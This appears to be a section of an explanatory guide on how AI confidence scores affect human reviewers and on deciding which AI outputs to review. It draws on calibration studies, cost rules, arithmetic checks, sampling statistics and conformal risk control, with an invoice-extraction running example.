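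Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "calibrated" confidence labels and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated ones. "Calibrated" here means that every right suggestion had a high label and every wrong one had a low label. Scores that are calibrated in the usual sense can still be high for wrong outputs, so the 20-point gain shows what a nearly perfect score could achieve.

Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles. No group saw suggestions without labels, so the study can't show whether labels are better than no labels. Participants seem to have valued the AI's confidence more than whether it was justified. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the usefulness of suggestions at an average of 2.48 with a high label and 1.87 with a low one. The averages for calibrated and miscalibrated labels were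 closer, at 2.21 and 2.09.

High confidence doesn't always persuade people. The 2025 study *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* found that people wrongly rejected confident AI judgments that accused someone.

### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared people who saw a score with people who didn't. Their 72 participants predicted whether people in a 1994 census had an income above $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After each prediction, they chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them saw a score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the AI is right about similar people.

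When participants saw the AI's confidence score, they chose its prediction more often if the score was above 80%. Without the score, they chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. The score helped them judge when to rely on the AI, but it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their final predictions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. When a low score led someone to keep their own prediction, it was usually no better than the AI's. When the score was high, the participant and the AI mostly agreed anyway. With only 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a small improvement. Participants also had no way to look up the answer, whereas a reviewer with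 the invoice open can compare the total with the amount due, so the result applies best to reviewers who have little besides the AI's output to go on.

People who use chatbots normally see text rather than a score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The models' own confidence, computed from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so readers didn't get most of the information about correctness that the models' probabilities contained. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

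The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the responses where this wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but those answers didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

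Relying too little on an AI can do as much harm as relying on it too much. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI was right about 76% of the time, yet participants got only 49.8% right after seeing its answers. For each extra point of confidence in their own first answer, the odds that they would adopt conflicting advice fell by about 42%. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of the chances to adopt correct advice, but they missed 64.5% when one AI agreed with their wrong answer. When teams had a right answer, they gave it up for wrong advice 1.7% of the time.

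### When a calibrated score conflicts with what the reviewer knows

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even a perfectly calibrated score can prevent a rational reviewer who has information of their own from making the best decisions. "Rational" here means, roughly, that a higher score or greater confidence of their own never makes the reviewer less willing to accept an output.

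The invoice batch can illustrate the argument. Suppose a reviewer glances at each invoice, notes whether the extracted total looks fine or odd, and then has to accept or reject it:

| Score | Reviewer's impression | Totals | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Fine | 750 | 745 (99%) |
| 0.95 | Odd | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| 0.60 | Fine | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 0.60 | Odd | 150 | 90 (60%) |

The scores are still calibrated, since 760 of the 800 totals and 120 of the 200 are correct. The reviewer's impressions are also informative: 97% of the totals that look fine are correct, compared with 53% of those that look odd.

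The invoices scored 0.60 have faint scans, which both lower the score and make the reviewer uneasy, so the unease adds no information beyond the score. If a total looks odd on an invoice scored 0.95, where the print is clear, the reason is probably information the system lacks, for instance that this supplier's bills are normally much larger.

If accepting a wrong total and rejecting a right one are equally bad, the best policy is to reject only the 50 totals that look odd despite a score of 0.95. That gives 900 right decisions out of 1,000. But a reviewer who finds higher scores reassuring won't reject an odd-looking total at 0.95 and accept one at 0.60. If they reject odd-looking totals at 0.95, they will also reject them at 0.60, which reduces the number of right decisions to 870. The best policy consistent with finding higher scores reassuring is to accept everything, which gives 880.

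Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure the conflict by the maximum alignment error. If $r(a,h)$ is the share of outputs that are correct when the AI's score is $a$ and the person's own confidence is $h$, it is

$$\max_{a\le a',\;h\le h'}\big[r(a,h)-r(a',h')\big]$$

This is the largest amount by which one case is more likely to be correct than another that looks at least as good on both measures. In the example, it is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. If it is zero, a rational person can make the best decisions. One way to bring it to zero is to recalibrate the score separately for each of the reviewer's impressions. The four groups would then have scores of 0.99, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.60, and the reviewer could simply follow them. The system would have to record the reviewer's impression before showing the score.

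The proof shows that such conflicts can occur, not that they are common. In existing data on four tasks, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone on only one, recognising cities in photographs. That task also had the fewest such conflicts, but the tasks differed in many other ways.

The same two researchers then ran a direct test with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers skewed which cards participants saw to vary how much the AI's probabilities conflicted with participants' own confidence. When participants' first guess was not the best one, they ended up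 with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the groups with less conflict. Skewing the cards also changed what participants could learn from them, so the conflict may not explain the whole difference. Recalibrating the AI's probabilities to fit participants' own confidence improved their guesses by only about 2 points.

The faint scan in the invoice example affects both the score and the reviewer, and people tend to overlook this kind of overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theory of how misjudging the overlap reduces the value of AI advice. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists made this mistake by treating the AI's predictions as independent of what they already knew. They also gave the predictions too little weight.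 On average, AI predictions didn't improve their performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

### Where reviewers look less carefully

A high score can reduce the effort people put into checking. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they check less when they have confidence in the AI, are in a hurry or think little is at stake. Some described lapses they hadn't noticed at the time, so reviewers' own accounts may understate how often they fail to check properly.

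Spending less time on high-scored outputs makes sense if they are rarely wrong, but some will be confident errors, which often arise because the model strongly favours a wrong answer. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), the AI graded 1,724 of 1,898 exam parts with high confidence and no request for review. If all of those marks had been accepted, 87 of them (5%) would have been more than a point away from the official mark. Reviewers who put less effort into high-scored outputs probably miss more of the errors there, but this is an inference, because the abstract of the fact-checking study reports the drop in effort but not how many confident errors people missed as a result.

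People may also become worse at spotting errors when nearly everything they check is correct. In the invoice batch, two in five of the totals scored 0.60 are wrong, so a reviewer of that queue is often reminded to be careful. Someone who spot-checks the totals scored 0.95 will find 19 correct ones for every error. Sending low-scored outputs to a reviewer therefore counters this effect in the review queue. The danger is greater in spot checks of accepted outputs, and with systems so accurate that even their low-scored outputs are mostly right.

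None of the experiments above varied the share of errors in a queue to test this, and the other evidence is indirect. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) reviews research on people who supervise automation, including pilots who checked too little when their workload was high. It also describes programmers who skimmed AI-written code instead of reading it. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, as summarised in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and did worse than recruiters with a weaker one. This is consistent with dulled attention, but the recruiters may also have trusted the better AI more, whatever share of its advice was right.

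Reviewers' confidence is a poor sign that they are checking well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high. The difference was small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but larger than the difference in their confidence between correct and incorrect advice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested displays for checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With a new display, people found errors faster and felt more confident but weren't meaningfully more accurate.

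### An arrest after a "100%" match

A Nevada case shows how someone can treat a score as certainty. In September 2023, facial recognition software at a Reno casino identified Jason Killinger, a truck driver, as a man the casino had banned. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* reports that body-camera footage recorded the police officer saying the software reported a 100% match. CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino's AI identification software now suing officer* gives the figure as 99.9%, so the exact number on the casino's screen is uncertain, but the footage is direct evidence of how the officer understood it.

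Killinger showed the officer a state driving licence and other documents in his own name. He also differed from the banned man in height, weight and eye colour. The officer arrested him anyway, and he spent about four hours in detention (This Is Reno, 2026). The officer later acknowledged in a deposition that he had no training in facial recognition.

Even at 99.9%, a match score is not the chance that two faces belong to the same person. The score didn't take into account the licence or the physical differences, which should have counted heavily against the match. One case can't show how often this happens, or whether the officer would have acted differently if he had heard a lower score.

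### Hiding or delaying the score

A score can help even if the reviewer never sees it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system and people recruited online judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI's score was the level of agreement among up to 50 runs. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's score was 0.62 or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

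That figure makes the threshold look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same sentences. The published rates also imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were above the threshold, so even if reviewers had corrected every error in the 280 sentences, more than half of the AI's errors would have remained.

The researchers then tested what to show people who check low-scored sentences. When the AI had judged a sentence wrongly, seeing its verdict and score made people significantly less accurate than having no help. Seeing the verdict alone had no statistically significant effect, but this doesn't establish that adding the score caused the harm. Showing the AI's verdict and reasoning, with or without the score, helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong.

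Showing only the search results and the passages that the AI had selected as evidence worked better. When the AI was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they got 64.0% right, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the majority vote of people who saw this evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that, on 122 low-confidence items, one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and did not change it significantly where the AI was wrong.

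In the other fact-checking experiment, the system decided the cases where the AI was confident, and people decided the rest. Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people the AI's predictions then had almost no benefit. The two results are compatible, because a quoted passage gives reviewers something to check rather than just the AI's conclusion.

Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice can also help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. But Fregosi and colleagues' participants all answered first and still gave up many right answers when wrong advice had a high confidence label. Answering first might also make people reject more correct advice, since those who feel sure of their first answer are less willing to change it.

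The best display may change as reviewers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test later with the same pool of people, people's individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-scored sentences, showing the evidence no longer gave a significant benefit. Showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdicts and score now made people less accurate than giving them no help. An organisation that tests a display on new reviewers should test it again after they have had some practice.

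## What should decide which outputs are reviewed, besides the score?

Whether an output is worth reviewing depends on the cost of an error, the cost of a review and how often reviewers miss an error, as well as on the chance that the output is correct. Lonkar combines these four quantities in one rule, under which two outputs with the same score can need different treatment.

### When a review pays for itself

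Let $q$ be the chance that an output is correct, and $L$ the average loss if it is wrong. An organisation that accepts the output without review can expect to lose $(1-q)L$. If it pays $c$ for a review, and $r$ is the chance that the output is still wrong afterwards, its expected cost is $c + rL$. The review is the cheaper choice when $c + rL < (1-q)L$. Dividing by $L$ and rearranging gives

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

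Suppose a review costs £2 and leaves a 1% chance of an error. For an invoice total with a calibrated score of 0.95, the rule gives these results:

| Loss from an error | Cut-off for $q$ | Expected cost if accepted | Expected cost if reviewed | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | −0.01 | £0.10 | £2.02 | Accept |
| £20 | 0.89 | £1.00 | £2.20 | Accept |
| £11,250 | 0.99 | £562.50 | £114.50 | Review |

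If a wrong output costs £2, the cut-off is below zero, so a review would cost more than it saved even if the output were certain to be wrong.

An organisation rarely knows $L$ exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. Under the rule, reviewing a total scored 0.95 saves money if an error would cost more than £50 on average. The threshold is about £5 for a score of 0.60 and £200 for 0.98. Someone who knows only that an error would cost at least a few hundred pounds can therefore decide to review the total scored 0.95.

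The value of $r$ covers both errors that the reviewer overlooks and errors that the reviewer introduces into correct outputs, and it probably varies with the score. A reviewer who leaves 1% of totals wrong has missed one error in 40 among totals scored 0.60, of which 40% are wrong, but one in five among totals scored 0.95, of which 5% are wrong. If $r$ were 0.01 at every score, no output with a 0.99 chance of being correct would be worth reviewing, however much was at stake. If the reviewer instead missed one error in five at every score and introduced none, $r$ would be $0.2(1-q)$, and with £11,250 at stake a review would be worth its cost for any output with less than a 0.9998 chance of being correct.

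Lonkar recommends measuring reviewers' reliability by recording whether they corrected an error, let one through, changed a correct output or passed the case on. Finding the errors they let through requires the extra work of checking some reviewed outputs a second time.

If reviewers don't have time for every output that the rule selects, they can start where a review saves the most. Before subtracting its own cost, a review saves $(1-q-r)L$ on average. That is £7.80 for a total scored 0.60 with £20 at stake and £450 for a total scored 0.95 with £11,250 at stake, so reviewers should check the higher-scored total first.

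To find the most an organisation should pay per review, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, divide the error costs that reviews avoid across a whole batch by the number of reviews. They calculate this break-even price separately for each dataset because it depends on how common the costly cases are and how many doubtful cases the system sends to people.

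### What is at stake in the item

The score can't be used to estimate the loss, $L$, because the calculations behind it discard the size of a possible error. Someone has to estimate $L$ by considering the item and how it will be used. Lonkar suggests considering how serious the error would be, how likely anyone is to use the field, whether the organisation could reverse the consequences, and how easily someone would notice the error. A regular supplier may return an overpayment within weeks, while money sent to a stranger's bank account may be impossible to recover.

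$L$ is the average loss across the errors that could occur, not the largest loss. In one version of the invoice batch, two of the 40 wrong totals scored 0.95 are £11,250 too high and the other 38 are £0.10 too high. The average loss per error is about £563, which puts the cut-off at 0.986. Reviewing all 800 high-scored totals would cost £1,600 and reduce expected losses from £22,500 to about £4,500. If all 40 errors were £0.10, the same £1,600 review would save less than £4.

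An invoice's extracted total can mislead reviewers about how much money is at stake. If the system reads £12,500 as £1,250, the error makes the invoice look small. A purchase order or the supplier's earlier bills provide a figure that the misreading can't affect.

When there is no evidence for how much money an error would lose, Lonkar recommends using severity classes and counting the errors in each. An organisation could then review every change of bank details, whatever the score, and accept descriptions of goods without review. This avoids inventing precise losses, but someone still has to judge which class each field belongs in.

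### Checks that do not depend on the score

Many documents contain related figures that software can compare. On an invoice, the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount, should equal the total. On a bank statement, each balance should equal the previous balance plus credits and minus debits. In a made-up statement from Lonkar, a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees takes the balance from 2,610,250 to 2,130,250. If a system reads the payment as a credit, the calculated balance is 3,090,250, or 960,000 more than the printed one. That difference is twice the payment, a typical sign that a debit was read as a credit.

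Unlike a confidence score, a failed arithmetic check can show how large an error is. If the system misreads only the total of an invoice, the gap between the total and the sum of its parts equals the size of the error, whether that is £0.10 or £11,250. The reviewer can then open the invoice with the largest gap first.

Such a check can also separate outputs with the same score. Suppose it fails for 30 of the 40 wrong totals scored 0.95 and for 8 of the 760 correct ones. A reviewer who opens those 38 invoices will find 30 errors, and 1.3% of the remaining 762 totals will be wrong. No threshold on the score alone could bring the error rate among accepted totals below 5%.

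These checks can also flag documents that the system read correctly and miss ones that it misread. A document may not add up because of rounding, an unlisted fee or the supplier's mistake, so Lonkar cautions that a failed check indicates an inconsistency and not necessarily a misreading. If the system drops the decimal point from every amount on the page, every figure is wrong but the sums still agree. An invoice may also add up when the supplier has charged the wrong price. Someone has to write the rules for each type of document and choose a tolerance. Allowing a difference of £1 would let the ten-pence errors through but still stop the tenfold ones.

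Reviewers also need to see the source. Lonkar proposes giving them a cropped image of the relevant part of the page, the exact text, the converted value, its row and column, the results of any arithmetic checks, and the score. For the payroll payment, the crop would show "(480,000.00)" in the debit column. A reviewer could see at once that the system had copied the digits correctly but lost the minus sign.

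Lonkar hasn't tested this display with reviewers, but it is consistent with the fact-checking experiment in which quoted evidence helped people more reliably than the AI's verdict did. The crop shows only the passage that the system used, so a reviewer who looks nowhere else will miss a second "Total Due" on the next page or a discount that the system left out.

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to outputs that have no sums to check. It describes functions, called model assertions, that take a model's inputs and outputs and flag combinations that are probably wrong. One flagged cars that vanished from a video for a moment and then came back. Others flagged three heavily overlapping vehicles, objects that a laser scanner detected and a camera didn't, and heart-rhythm classifications that changed and changed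 back within 30 seconds. None took more than 60 lines of code.

For the video test, Kang and colleagues looked at the ten highest-confidence errors that each assertion found. Some had confidence scores at the 94th percentile of all detected objects, so a reviewer who worked upwards from the lowest scores would have had to check about 94% of the objects to reach them.

The researchers also inspected 50 flagged examples for each assertion, and the model had made an error in 88% to 100% of them. The assertions therefore raised few false alarms, but this figure doesn't measure how many errors they missed. An assertion finds only the kinds of error that someone has thought to describe. Video also suits the method unusually well, because each frame can be compared with the frames before and after it.

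An invoice has fewer such neighbours, but it can be compared with the supplier's past invoices. An assertion could flag any total more than five times the supplier's usual bill, or a bank account that differs from the one on the last invoice. The first check would catch most tenfold overstatements, whatever their scores, but it would also flag some large, genuine bills.

### Random checks of high-scored outputs

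Rules miss the errors that nobody anticipated. To estimate how many there are, the organisation has to check a random sample of the outputs it would otherwise accept. This sample will catch few of the errors, since checking 5% of the 800 high-scored totals would find two of the 40 errors on average.

A sample without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and outputs are independent, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, which means

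$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.001$, this gives 2,995. Stricter limits need far larger samples:

| To show that the error rate is below | Outputs to check, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A useful shortcut is that after $n$ checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$.

Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs are wrong would take 2,995 checks without an error, which would cost about £6,000 at £2 per check. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing. If the organisation had planned from the start to allow one error, it would need about 4,740 checks.

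The calculation also assumes that errors in different outputs are independent. Invoices from one supplier often share a layout, so the system tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If that always happened, 2,995 invoices from 100 suppliers would amount to only 100 independent observations, and finding no errors would show only that the error rate is below about 3%. *PathoSafe* reports a similar problem in medical microscopy, where many cells come from the same slide. When its analysis treated cells as independent, the promised limit on errors held in only 20% of repeated splits of the data. Treating each slide as one unit better reflects the evidence but gives a much looser limit.

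Organisations can sample more of the outputs that matter most. Lonkar recommends oversampling rare but consequential cases and then correcting for it in the overall estimate. For example, a reviewer could check every accepted invoice with a purchase order above £5,000 and one in 20 of the rest, counting each error among the rest as 20 when estimating the total. This covers all the large invoices, but the estimate for small ones is less precise than if the reviewer had spread the same effort evenly.

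### Setting a limit on the average loss

An organisation may want to limit losses rather than count errors. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to choose a threshold that does this, using outputs that someone has already marked and a loss for each error.

Applied to review, the method starts with $n$ marked outputs and works out what each would cost at every possible threshold $\lambda$. An output costs nothing if it is correct or if its score is below the threshold, because a reviewer then deals with it. (This treats reviewers as perfect.) If the system would accept a wrong output, the cost is the loss from that error. The method then picks the lowest threshold for which

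$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss from the marked outputs at that threshold, $\alpha$ is the limit, and $B$ is the largest loss that any output could cause. The second term allows for the next output causing a loss of $B$. If no threshold meets the condition, every output goes to a reviewer.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the next output is then at most $\alpha$. The proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any output. It also requires the marked outputs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. A change in the work can break that condition. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four conformal methods with a 95% target to cancer patients from other cohorts, and none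 reached more than about 85%.

The method needs a larger marked sample when the maximum possible loss is higher. Suppose an error in an invoice total can cost up to £11,250 and the organisation wants an average loss of at most £5 per invoice. With 1,000 marked invoices, $B/(n+1)$ alone is £11.24, so no threshold qualifies, even if the sample contains no errors. The organisation needs at least 2,249 marked invoices before the system can accept anything, and more if any accepted total in the sample is wrong. Valuing every error at £1 would remove this difficulty but ignore how much each error could cost.

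The limit applies to the average loss across outputs, so a limit of £5 would allow one invoice in 2,250 to cause a loss of £11,250 if the others caused none. The average is also taken over the samples that could have been used to set the threshold, so the average loss with any one threshold can still exceed the limit. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of tumour pixels that a model missed. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit.

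*CHOIR* (2026) adapts the method to predict injury severity in road crashes as a range of severity levels. A range that leaves out the reported injury is penalised more heavily if that injury is more serious. The guarantee limits the average penalty, so it doesn't apply to any particular crash. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the approach to measures of risk other than the average, which may suit organisations that worry mainly about rare, large losses.

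Many organisations would rather limit the error rate among accepted outputs, but the original method doesn't cover it. If the outputs that a higher threshold removes are wrong less often than those that remain, the error rate among accepted outputs goes up. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the choice of threshold is stable. To measure stability, one removes each marked output in turn and counts how many places the threshold moves in the ranking of scores. If $K$ is the largest such move, the error rate among accepted outputs is at most

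$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

With a target of 5%, 1,000 marked outputs and an average $K$ of 5, the guaranteed limit is about 6%. Scores that rank outputs well tend to keep $K$ small, so a poor score weakens the guarantee and reduces coverage.

An overall guarantee can also hold while the method fails on the most costly cases. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction, an earlier method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one, on 15 datasets with a rare, costly class, such as fraud or equipment failure. The sets met their overall target, but in the worst cases they contained the right answer for less than 1% of the rare class. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the share of rare cases whose sets contained the right answer by 61.7 percentage points on average. The system then sends a case to a person if its set contains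 both answers or neither.

Setting a separate threshold for a rare class requires enough labelled examples of that class, which may be hard to find. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) notes that the same few serious cases must often be used to correct the scores, set the threshold and test the result. A threshold setting that sends few patients to clinicians may then lack adequate evidence, even if its average results look acceptable.

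### Scores trained to avoid harmful errors

Developers can also make the score itself account for harm. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for emergency departments, where staff sort patients into five levels of urgency. Its model predicts the level from vital signs, basic details and the patient's main complaint. Rating a patient as less urgent than they are may delay treatment, so the researchers penalised this three times as heavily as rating a patient too urgent by the same number of levels.

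The score combines seven signals, including how complete the patient's data are, how far the predictions from the text and the vital signs disagree, and how clearly one level beats the next. If $C_i$ is the expected penalty for patient $i$ and $s_i$ the score, training reduces

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i C_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

The model can lower this average by giving low scores to patients for whom a mistake would be likely and harmful. A second term penalises the model if the average score falls below a target, because otherwise it could pass almost every patient to a clinician.

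Qiang and colleagues tested the score on two sets of hospital records. In one, which had 418,100 visits, the average penalty was 0.208 when the system kept the 80% of patients with the highest scores. It was 0.315 when the researchers selected patients by the model's top probability, and 0.239 with another method that took penalties into account. Training the score with an ordinary classification loss raised the penalty to 0.258.

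Results from the other hospital suggest that withholding the outputs with the lowest scores removes a larger share of the more harmful errors, those where the level is too low. Across all patients there, the model assigned too low a level to 11.2% and too high a level to 16.3%, so 41% of its errors were too low. Among the 80% of patients with the highest scores, 17.1% got a wrong level, and the share of errors that were too low fell to 31%. But 5.3% of these patients, about one in 19, still got too low a level.

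Fewer dangerous errors come at the price of more false alarms. These are the results for all patients in the larger set:

| Penalty for too low a level, relative to too high | Patients rated too low | Patients rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

How realistically this system accounts for harm depends on its penalty. The penalty is the same for placing the most urgent kind of patient one level too low as for doing so with a mildly ill patient, although the first mistake could be fatal. A hospital that disagrees with these penalties would have to retrain the model. The score also no longer estimates the chance that the output is correct, so it can't serve as $q$ in Lonkar's rule, and using it there would count the harm twice.

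### Systems that report why they are unsure

A reviewer can't tell from a single number whether to get a better copy, ask a specialist or rewrite an unclear policy. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models report a reason for doubt when moderating online content. Besides "yes" or "no", a model could answer that the evidence was inconclusive, for instance because a video frame was ambiguous, or that the policy didn't cover the case. The researchers propose sending the first kind of case to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the policy.

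They then trained a small statistical model to predict whether a verdict was right, using these two flags, the model's stated confidence, and the probabilities of its possible answers. On a set of 1,680 texts, this combined score ranked right verdicts above wrong ones better than any of the simpler scores for all seven models tested. For GPT-4o mini, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93. F1, another measure of how well the score separated right from wrong verdicts, rose from 81% to 94%. The 94% measures how well the score predicted the model's mistakes, not how much content the model moderated correctly.

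The combined score's main practical benefit was a smaller review queue. The published rates imply that GPT-4o mini made 150 errors in 900 test verdicts. Reviewers would have had to check 331 verdicts to catch 117 of those errors with the best simpler score, compared with 148 verdicts to catch 105 with the combined score.

Whether this saves money depends on the price of a review. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell from $132 to $38. But their formula charges for each missed error and also subtracts the loss avoided on each caught one, so it counts the value of catching an error twice. They set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error. If each missed error counts once, using the combined score costs as much as 140 errors, using the simpler score as much as 245, and reviewing nothing as much as 150. At that review price, under Lonkar's rule with a perfect reviewer, a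 person would review only verdicts with less than a 36% chance of being right.

The results were less consistent on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The combined score ranked verdicts better than the simpler scores did for three of nine models, and worse for the other six, though mostly by a small margin. It also needs marked examples for training and access to token probabilities.

The flags occurred in under 5% of cases. Leaving them out visibly raised costs for two Gemini models, but token probabilities mattered more for most models. A flag can help predict errors without giving the true reason for the doubt, so an organisation should check some flagged cases before it rewrites a policy. A model can flag only the gaps it detects, so it would probably miss cases like the "Trademarks" clause, where nothing in the input suggests that a definition is missing.
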